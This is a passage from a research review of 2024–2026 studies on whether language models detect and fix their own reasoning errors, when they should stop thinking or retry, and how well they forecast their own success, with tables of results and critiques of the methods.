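| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

In one case the altered text gave a worker's overtime pay as 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 calculated with this figure, then corrected itself, writing that the problem gave 1.2.

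In Silver and colleagues' test, the solution is unfinished, so the model has to keep writing, and any step that returns to the problem's wording may expose the error. In Tsui's test, the error has already led to a wrong answer, so the model has to go back to a question it appears to have answered. Silver and colleagues also compared recovery with a run that had no error, while Tsui compared it with recovery from the same error made by the user.

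The two papers' results are more similar than their titles suggest. In both tests, the strongest reasoning models recovered well and the smaller non-reasoning models mostly didn't. Llama 3.3 70B solved 45% as many GSM8K problems with Silver and colleagues' errors as without them. In Tsui's version of GSM8K, the same model recovered from its own errors 31% as often as from the user's.

Whether a model checks its reasoning can also depend on the style of that reasoning. QwQ's accuracy was 66% when it continued its own altered opening but 24% when it continued one written by another model. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style did not trigger QwQ's usual self-questioning. DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with both openings.

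Planted errors are probably easier to notice than natural ones, because the model would have been unlikely to write them. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Prompting a model to look again may therefore do little for most natural errors, since it usually doesn't correct them even when they appear to be someone else's.

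### Thinking past the right answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, cut off a model's reasoning at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens and recorded its answer at each length. If the model tried to finish sooner, they added "Wait" to keep it going. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored as follows.

| Tokens of working | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
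|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

The first 8,000 tokens raised accuracy by nearly 26 points and the next 8,000 by about 1. The best length also depended on difficulty, with accuracy on MATH-500 peaking at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest, so no single limit would suit every problem.

Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This doesn't fit their accuracy figures, which kept rising until 12,000 tokens. They also describe each flip count as covering all the flips from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting length increases, but the number of right-to-wrong flips grows from 31 to 83.

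The accuracy figures are a safer guide, and they are stronger evidence that further thinking stops helping than that it does harm. The drop at the end of the table is about half a problem out of 60. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of five questions.

Models sometimes abandon a right answer after reconsidering it. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the cases in which a right answer changed to a wrong one, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, later decided that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The added "Wait" may have caused some of these changes, just as it led Tsui's models to reconsider wrong answers. Accuracy was similarly low when the reasoning grew long without an added "Wait", but most of those cases were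 hard problems, where accuracy would be low anyway.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models can identify a good stopping point but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. In ordinary runs, models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters often kept generating text after reaching the right answer. One model gave the answer after 500 tokens, then generated another 452.

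Their alternative develops several partial workings side by side and keeps those with the highest average probability per token. It treats a working as complete once the end marker appears among the likely next tokens. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with an average of 2,609 tokens when it kept four workings at a time, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for a single random run. In the workings that this search kept, the end marker tended to be the most likely next token as soon as it appeared among the likely ones.

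That is weaker evidence than the title suggests. A model writing a single chain of reasoning has no alternatives to compare it with, and the search selects for better reasoning as well as for stopping earlier. The 84% baseline also looks low, since the same model scored 91.6% on the full MATH-500 in the paper's main results, though under different settings.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They used a version of the search to produce two of every eight practice attempts during reinforcement learning, then tested Qwen3-8B with ordinary single runs. On MATH-500 it scored 95.0% with 3,015 tokens, compared with 93.6% and 4,470 tokens after the same training without the search. Before either kind of training, it had scored 94.4% with 5,640 tokens. So a model can learn to stop much earlier on problems like these with little or no loss of accuracy, whether or not it could already detect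 when to stop before training.

### Finding a strategy and completing it

A model that has thought about a hard problem for a while without solving it may have found the right idea and need more time to work it out. In that case, the next block of thinking is more likely to succeed than the first. A forecast that treats each block as an independent chance of success, like a fresh attempt with a perfect verifier, doesn't account for this.

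Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, model these two stages separately. Let α be the chance of finding a workable strategy in any block, if the model hasn't already found one. Let ε(j) be the chance of completing the proof within j blocks, counting the block in which the model found the strategy. The chance of success within K blocks is then

s(K) = α × ε(K) + α(1 − α) × ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1) × ε(1).

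Each term covers one block in which the model could discover a strategy. Suppose α is 20%, and that a model that finds a strategy finishes in the same block half the time and otherwise in the next. The chance of success in one block is then 10%. If blocks were independent, the chance of success within two would be 19%, but the two-stage formula gives 28%. After one failed block, the model has a 20% chance of succeeding in the next block if it continues, compared with 10% if it starts again.

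If every strategy leads to a proof within its first block, the two forecasts agree, and continuing is no better than starting again. If some strategies never lead to a proof, starting again can be better.

To measure the second stage, Hasan and colleagues gave models a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how long the models took to complete the proof. The test used 57 olympiad problems, with three runs per problem and up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens per run. Each run was one long conversation that alternated prompted critiques and revisions, rather than a single unprompted attempt.

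Given a strategy as a hint, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 by the eighth. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first and 153 by the eighth. Hasan and colleagues then predicted how many runs would succeed without the hint. For Opus, the typical error was 7.2 runs out of 171 when they treated blocks as independent and 2.9 when they used the two-stage model. For GPT-5.5, which rarely needed extra time to complete a proof, the independent forecast was slightly better, with an error of 2.4 runs compared with 3.7 for the two-stage model.

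Whether continuing or restarting was better also differed by model. Hasan and colleagues scored each policy by how many fewer successes it achieved per checkpoint than a policy that made the better choice on every problem.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Two-stage forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
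| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The forecast beat both fixed policies for three of the four models, but by at most about one run in 171. For Muse, always restarting was better, possibly because Muse often stopped too soon. A run could end early if two critiques in a row found no gap in the proof, and extra budget couldn't help it after that. Of Muse's 171 runs, 38 ended this way without ever producing a correct proof, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4, 4 for Opus and none for GPT-5.5.

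An agent facing a new problem won't have a correct strategy to test itself with. When Hasan and colleagues estimated completion times for Opus from other problems, the typical error over four blocks was 5.0 runs. A comparable independent forecast had an error of 6.2 runs, and using strategies for the problems themselves reduced the error to 3.4.

### Predicting from hidden states whether to continue

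A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token, may contain information about its progress that is missing from its text. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, or probe, to read these states while a model was working. Their method, BELT, predicts four things: whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will appear at any later point, and whether the final answer will match the current one.

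Together, these predictions can distinguish a wrong answer that more thinking would correct from one that it wouldn't. Confidence in the current answer can't make this distinction. A simple rule combines the predictions with a price per token to decide whether to stop.

To train the probe, Ni and colleagues took complete chains of reasoning, made the model answer at regular points in each one, and graded the answers. They therefore knew how the model would have done if it had stopped at each point and if it had continued.

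On mathematics problems from outside the training sets, BELT saved 41% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think without lowering accuracy. Those savings come from the stopping rules that did best on the test problems. When Ni and colleagues chose the rule on separate data and accepted a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy, BELT still saved 41% to 44% of tokens for Qwen3. Cutting Qwen3's tokens by half with a fixed length limit lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 55.4%, while using BELT to decide when to stop lowered it only to 65.1%.

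Predicting how the working would continue helped more than judging the current answer alone. With a one-point loss allowed, BELT's features saved 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than a rule that used only the working's length and the chance that the current answer was right. Individual predictions about later answers added less. For example, predicting whether a right answer would appear later saved about 2 points more than predicting only the current and final outcomes.

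Ni and colleagues also applied the OLMo probe, trained only on mathematics, to an agent playing two text games. In ScienceWorld, it cut 85% of the agent's thinking without lowering its score. In AlfWorld, where thinking raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version cut 20% at the same success rate, with a wide margin of error. So the probe transferred to a new kind of task, but it cut much more in the game where thinking helped the agent little. Both language models are small, and larger ones may do less unnecessary thinking.

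### Dividing effort between problems

Working longer on one problem can leave less time for others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam had a single token budget for all of the model's working, and the prompt showed how many points each question was worth. To score well, a model had to judge which questions it could solve with few tokens and when to give up on the others.

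The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In 20-question exams, the five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves made a substantial attempt at only 40% of the questions on average, compared with 80% in 5-question exams. How many points each question carried had almost no effect on which questions the models tried first or how much effort they made. When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hardest questions first lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 16 to 19 points on average.

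Fan and colleagues also gave each model the questions one at a time, with a limit of 40,960 tokens. In one set of 10-question exams, the models used 32% of their tokens on questions that they had got wrong even with this larger limit. A single failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, but those tokens probably did little good. The models were no better than chance at choosing the questions that offered the most points per token.

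Telling the models to plan their budget led most of them to attempt more questions, but not to favor the more valuable ones. They may have had trouble tracking how many tokens remained, though this wouldn't explain why they ignored how many points each question was worth. A harness can avoid some of the loss by dividing the budget for them. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens, by 5 points on average. In 5-question exams, however, the shared budget worked better by 2.6 points.

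People seem to give up sooner on problems they won't solve. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared existing records of people and six open reasoning models on the same tasks. The main task was a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a grid. The models also tended to write longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30.

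Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people failed quickly and others only after a lot of work, with a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed human attempts and 79 in the slowest.

A test of intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern less clearly. In a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but each model made only five to eight errors. Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, with one attempt each, so the model results don't show that a particular model is more likely to fail when it thinks for longer. People may also stop because they are bored or in a hurry, which would shorten their failed attempts even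 if they were no better than models at judging whether they could still succeed.

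## Foreseeing success, spotting an error, and knowing it can be fixed

A model that keeps working on a problem it won't solve may have overestimated its chance of success at the start, failed to detect that its approach wasn't working, or detected this but wrongly predicted that it would recover. Researchers who measure these judgments separately have found that a model can be good at one and poor at another.

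### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Coding agents expect to succeed far more often than they do. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large changes to real software projects. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, once before the work, from the task and the existing code, and once afterwards, when it could see the finished patch. In a variant of the second estimate, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs first. The estimating agents could read files but couldn't run tests.

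| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Forecasts made before the work had an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. Ordinary reviews of the finished patch scored lower for all three, at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.51, even though the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is significant by itself. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's forecasts, for example, runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

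Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser runs on. After reading a coherent-looking patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

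Reviews can also be more accurate than forecasts. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical or simulated space. All eight models assessed the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, though they still tended to overestimate how much they had completed. Such agents can often observe the results of their actions, whereas the reviewers of the patches couldn't run them.

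Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and the other two models' averages also fell. The averages fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a harness that stopped runs when the estimate dropped would have abandoned successful runs about as often as failing ones.

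Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite drift. They had ten models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems, and asked for an estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on the others, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the rest. The difference between the two studies may be partly because the agents here judged their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge it.

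Looking for bugs lowered the estimates but didn't necessarily make them more informative. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't. Statistically correcting the original estimates would have calibrated them much better, with an average gap of 1 point between stated and actual success rates instead of 30. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on patches that worked and 16 on patches that didn't, so looking for bugs may have added information, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

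Newer models aren't reliably better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues also asked models from three companies to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

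### Becoming cautious without becoming more discerning

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether failure makes models more careful. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. Each contract had a 50% chance of being for a task that the model could solve. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined the offer, and learned the result if it had accepted.

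Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit. All the models remained overconfident, even when given a record of their failures.

Sonnet earned more without getting better at telling tasks it could solve from tasks it couldn't. If a model accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't, it earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered. A model that ranks tasks equally well but accepts every contract earns nothing.

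The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. Each model had a fairly consistent threshold and accepted contracts only when its stated chance of success was above it. The losses here came from the estimates. A model that gives itself an 80% chance expects to make 60 cents on a contract, but if its true chance is 50%, it makes nothing on average. Agents don't always act on their judgments this consistently, though. The models also made these forecasts without reasoning, because a model allowed to reason could have solved the task before stating its chances.

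### A low chance of success can mean two things

Even an accurate forecast of whether the first attempt will succeed isn't enough to decide whether to retry. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), models made 32 fresh attempts at each of many arithmetic problems. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, the small reasoning model R1-14B was right 14% of the time on the first attempt but solved 84% of the problems within 32 attempts. With seven or more digits, it solved none of the problems in 32 attempts.

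A forecast of "probably won't succeed" would have been correct for both groups, but retrying was useful only for the six-digit problems. To decide when to retry, a model would have to distinguish a 14% chance of success from no chance. Agents that overestimate their success by 30 to 50 percentage points are unlikely to make that distinction.

A high AUROC pooled over many tasks wouldn't prove that an agent can make this distinction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooled scores mix the ability to predict how a particular run will go with the ability to recognize which tasks are difficult.

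### Failures that raise no alarm

An agent that could repair a failure may never get the chance, because nothing detects it. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program and then leave it to run by itself. The programs played three games, managed the capacity of a simulated online service, or compiled a daily report from several apps. For many of these programs, the agents' instructions also required checks that would raise an alarm if something the program relied on stopped being true.

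Cao and colleagues then changed the environment in ways the agents hadn't seen. They counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original performance. To measure repair separately from detection, they also called agents back to fix failures that had raised no alarm.

The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in another arcade game, Kangaroo, 64% in the online service and 89% in the daily report. They caught all eight failures in the third game. But once called, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the daily report. These counts include failures of programs that had no checks.

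In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program playing it checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. Cao and colleagues changed the game so that divers swam away from the submarine, and it never reached any of them. The check therefore had nothing to test, and the program raised no alarm even though it rescued nobody.

Codex could detect such failures when it looked for them. Given unlabelled recordings of its Seaquest programs, it classified the game as changed in all 120 recordings of failures and in none of the 80 recordings of the unchanged game. Its checks were poor mainly because they tested small mechanisms instead of whether the program still did its job. A one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% of the Seaquest failures.

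Cao and colleagues nearly solved the problem for Codex by adding a paragraph explaining that only a broken check could call the agent back. In new Seaquest programs, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6%, because every program now checked that rescues kept happening. In the daily report, it fell from 95% to zero. Cao and colleagues had predicted that the new checks would still miss at least 30% of the Seaquest failures. The same explanation did little for three open models, whose checks still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

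Better detection would have helped Codex much more than better repair. Cao and colleagues simulated ten-day runs of Seaquest programs that failed partway through. The programs kept 35% of their normal output if nothing called the agent, 46% if their own checks called it and 81% if an outside monitor did. If the programs still relied on their own checks, perfect repair would have added only 1 percentage point.

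Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, had the opposite problem. Their repairs rarely worked, so detecting a failure helped them little. When they managed the online service, the outside monitor raised output only from 38% to about 46%.

### When an alert is enough

Codex repaired the Seaquest failures about as well after a bare alert as after a full report of what had gone wrong, with a difference of 0.01 and a 90% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.02. It also did about as well when called with no information at all. This evidence is narrow because three changes to the game produced 102 of the 107 failures.

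The agent could also run its program in the changed game, see it fail and test a repair. A bare alert may have been enough because the agent could find out the rest itself.

*SecondChance* (2026) reports a very different result for agents that resumed a task just after making an error. Across 12 models, telling the agent that an error had occurred, or where, barely changed how often it corrected the error, but giving it a repair plan helped a lot. Even with a plan, on errors with a demonstrated fix, the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries, and six models completed fewer than 10%. Twelve of the 57 errors were not corrected by any model.

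These agents seem to have needed a way to fix their errors more than they needed a warning. This fits the earlier results on failed programs, where knowing which lines to change helped much less than knowing how to change them. An alert is most useful to an agent that can investigate the failure and already has the skill to fix it, so predicting whether an alert will help requires predicting whether the agent can fix the error.

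### Which wrong answers can a model correct?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured confidence, error detection and correction on the same questions. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels. Next, given the question and its answer, it replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, given its answer and its verdict, it answered the question again. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling couldn't make the second answer differ from the first.

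Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Altogether it changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of those became right.

These figures imply a repair rate of about one in six and a damage rate below 1%. The first prompt prohibited reasoning but the second answers often included it, so some of the repairs may have come from having more room to reason, as in Lee's experiments.

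The model's stated confidence predicted moderately well whether its first answer was right (AUROC 0.74). It was also a fair predictor of which wrong answers the model would reject. But among the wrong answers that the model changed, confidence barely predicted which ones became right (AUROC 0.524).

The strength of the model's verdict (how much more likely it was to reply Y than N) was also very good at predicting whether the model would change a wrong answer (0.907), but nearly useless for predicting whether the change would work (0.531). When the model changed a wrong answer, it succeeded about a third of the time, whether it had rejected that answer or endorsed it. The model could therefore detect some of its errors, but its verdicts did not usefully indicate which ones it could fix.

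### Reading a forecast from the model's activations

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for a better forecast in the model's activations, the internal numbers that Ni and colleagues' probe also read. In Gemma 3 27B, each layer computes 5,376 of them for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and turns the total into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₃₇₆h₅₃₇₆))).

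Here the h values are the activations. The experimenter chooses the weights w and the constant b by fitting the formula to examples with known outcomes, then keeps them fixed and tests the formula on examples not used in the fitting. The language model doesn't change.

They read the activations at the line break right after the model's answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations couldn't depend on the later request to check the answer. The table compares the probe with the best combination of other information, such as stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

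| What the score had to predict | AUROC without activations | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would endorse its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it would change a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer would become right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probe predicted the model's verdict almost perfectly, but it only weakly predicted whether a correction would succeed (AUROC 0.614). If its scores for successful and failed corrections follow bell curves of equal width, about 41% of the changed answers in the higher-scoring half would become right, compared with about 26% in the lower-scoring half and about a third overall.

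Kumaran and colleagues report that a probe on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted which wrong answers would become right with an AUROC of 0.774. This figure isn't comparable with Gemma's 0.614 because it includes wrong answers that the model didn't change. Unchanged answers almost always stay wrong, so a probe can score well by predicting whether the model will change its answer. A combination of the model's other outputs reached 0.719 on the same test. Among changed answers only, Qwen's probe scored 0.679, a little better than Gemma's.

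The probe did better still, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma judged wrong answers written by another model. These planted answers ranged from plausible alternatives to answers about something completely different. But fixing a planted error is a different task from fixing one of Gemma's own, because Gemma would have answered most of these questions correctly by itself. When it changed a planted answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. Predicting whether it could fix the error was therefore close to predicting whether it knew the answer. The strength of the verdict also had some predictive value here, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71.

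Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the "neutral" cases, since the model rarely changed its answer on the rest. The probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.862. Correcting an answer is easier in this task because only two labels remain once the model rejects its first.

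### Tests that altered the activations

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations at the line break to see whether the model's verdicts would change. They measured error detection with d′, which is zero when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often and rises as it distinguishes them better.

Researchers first replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This removed nearly all information about the answer, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in one middle layer, raised d′ to 0.89. Those activations therefore carry enough information for the model to detect many of its errors.

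The model doesn't depend on the activations at the line break, however. Removing them had no effect unless Kumaran and colleagues also removed those at the last token of the answer, which seem to carry much of the same information. Probes could also predict the verdict from two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. A signal can therefore be easy to decode without influencing the model's behaviour.

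All of these tests were about the model's verdict on its first answer. None changed the activations and then checked whether the second answer was right, so there is no causal evidence that the model uses the weaker signal about whether an error can be fixed.

### Does the model know what it can fix?

The evidence doesn't quite support Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. A probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with successful corrections, including the topic of the question. If Gemma corrects mistakes about football more often than mistakes about film, a probe could score above chance by recognising football questions, even if the activations contained no assessment by the model of what it knows.

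Their controls only partly rule this out. A classifier that used just the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.585. They call this near chance, but if it was measured on the same changed answers, it isn't far below 0.614. A probe at the third token of the question found no signal, but the model had processed only the first few words by then, too little to reflect how hard the question was.

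They also sampled 20 fresh answers to each question to estimate how reliably the model could answer it, and found that the probe added information beyond this estimate. This comparison, with AUROCs above 0.9, appears to cover all of the answers, most of which were right and stayed right. It therefore provides little evidence about the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish what an experimenter can decode from what the model can use. For some of a model's wrong answers, a trained classifier could find the right answer in the activations. These errors were no easier to fix than errors in general. When the experimenters edited the activations to bring out the right answer, they succeeded on 74% to 90% of these errors, compared with 83% to 92% of all errors.

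Neither Gemma's confidence nor its verdicts distinguished the errors it could fix from those it couldn't, so Gemma didn't know the difference if knowing means being able to report it or act on it. If knowing only requires the information to be present somewhere in the model, the probe is weak evidence that Gemma knew, because the topic and difficulty of the question could also explain the probe's result.

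A harness designer may not need to settle this, because a probe that detects only a question's difficulty can still be useful if it predicts which retries will succeed. The practical limits matter more. The designer needs access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have, and graded second attempts from the same kind of task. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes for successful corrections on trivia and on MNLI, and neither transferred to the other task. The trivia probe scored 0.547 on MNLI, and the MNLI probe scored 0.477 on trivia. By contrast, a probe trained on MNLI to predict the model's verdict scored 0.934 on trivia.

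Both models were also small by current standards, and the tasks required only a short answer or a label. It is still unclear whether activations could be used to predict if a coding agent can repair a failed patch. Zhang's gate, which uses features of the first answer, avoids some of these requirements, as does training the model itself to forecast the gain.

### Predicting an answer without seeing it

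In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested how well models can use information about themselves, without relying on self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Many models tended to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's length and topic.

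The Second Chance Game sounds closer to a test of retrying. The model sees a question it has answered before, a message that its answer was wrong, and an instruction to choose a different one. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so to be sure of choosing something different, it has to work out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the message said the earlier response had been lost. The score is the increase in changed answers from the neutral version to the real game, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is 30/80, or 0.375.

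Many recent models scored above zero, but the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded without predicting their earlier answer, for example by choosing more randomly. Ackerman tested alternative strategies like this and could rule them all out as explanations for success on both sets of questions for only three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

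The game tests something narrower than whether an error can be fixed, because any different answer counts as a success, even a wrong one. The model was sometimes told that its earlier answer was wrong when it was right, and in those rounds it could succeed only by switching to a wrong one. A model could therefore play perfectly by predicting its first answer every time, without knowing whether its next answer would be any better.

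## Training a model to predict the gain from another attempt

Developers can train a model to predict whether its next answer would be better, because during training they can generate that answer and compare it with the first. The most direct attempt came in 2024, when Manvi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict how a fresh answer would compare with the one it had just given.

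### Learning from pairs of answers

The model answered each of tens of thousands of real user prompts twice. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, scored both answers. If the scores differed by more than 0.01, the higher-scoring answer counted as a win and the other as a loss. Otherwise both counted as ties.

Fine-tuning taught the model to answer the question "Would you do better if you started over?" with "Yes" after a loss and "No" after a win or a tie. To get a forecast, the harness adds this question after an answer and divides the probability of "No" by the combined probability of "No" and "Yes". The result estimates the chance that a fresh attempt would be no better, and it takes only one extra token.

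A single label is unreliable because a good answer can lose to another attempt that happens to be better. Over many examples, however, the model does best in training when its probability of "No" matches how often similar answers win or tie.

About 40% of the pairs were ties, so a typical answer lost to a fresh attempt only about 30% of the time. Ties occur on prompts where trying again changes little, either because the answer is already as good as the model can produce or because all its attempts are equally bad. Without ties in the training data, the model would learn only which of two different answers is better. On a question it always answers equally well, its forecast would then be close to 50%, which would wrongly suggest a retry. The argument is sound, but Manvi and colleagues didn't test it directly. They compared training with and without ties only for picking the best of 16 answers,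 where ties made little difference.

They also cut the training answers off at random points and kept the original labels, so the model learned to forecast from just the beginning of an answer. This lets a harness drop weak answers early. When it started 16 answers per prompt and dropped the 12 least promising after 128 tokens, it generated 56% fewer tokens than if it had finished all 16. The final answer beat GPT-4's on 33.2% of prompts, compared with 33.8% when no answers were dropped. Keeping four answers at random would have given 29.1%.

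### What the forecast added

Using the forecasts to choose among 16 complete answers raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 21% to 34% on AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 varied prompts, and its accuracy on GSM8K from 84% to 91%. When asked the same question without fine-tuning, the model reached only 24% on AlpacaEval and 87% on GSM8K.

Those results show that the forecast is useful for choosing between answers. To test whether it is also useful for deciding when to retry, Manvi and colleagues had the harness keep generating answers until one had a high enough forecast. They compared this with generating a fixed number of answers, and with stopping when the reward model's score was high enough. All three methods used the forecast to choose the final answer.

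| What decides whether to retry | GSM8K accuracy, about 2 answers per question | GSM8K accuracy, about 4 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed number of answers) | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| The reward model's score | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| The trained forecast | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The reward model was slightly better than the forecast at choosing among 16 answers, but it was almost useless for deciding when to retry. A low score can mean either that the answering model gave a poor answer to a question it could answer well, or that the question is too hard for it. The trained forecast seems to have distinguished these cases at least some of the time.

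In the best-known result, the model achieved 74% of the improvement from 16 answers with an average of 1.2. This result is for GSM8K alone, and the forecast may not explain all of it. The harness generated the first answer at temperature zero and raised the temperature for later ones. Without this schedule, an average of 1.4 answers achieved 56% of the improvement. Some of the difference could come from first answers being more accurate at temperature zero.

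In the training data, a "better" answer is one that the reward model scored higher. If the reward model scores polished answers above correct ones, the forecasts will have the same bias. Manvi and colleagues graded GSM8K answers against the official ones, so on that benchmark, at least, the forecasts also held for correctness. They tested one model and measured how much computation the forecasts saved, but did not report how well calibrated the forecasts were.

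### Forecasting from the question alone

A harness could save more compute if it could predict how many attempts are worth making on a question before making any. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained predictors to estimate this from a language model's internal representation of the question. For tasks with a perfect verifier, the predictor estimates p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. After k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving the task. The harness assigns each attempt to the question with the largest predicted gain.

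On mathematics problems, with a budget of at least eight attempts per problem, allocating attempts by predicted gain matched the success rate of giving every problem the same number, using 25% to 50% fewer attempts. On programming problems, half of which the model never solved, it did worse than a fixed number at larger budgets.

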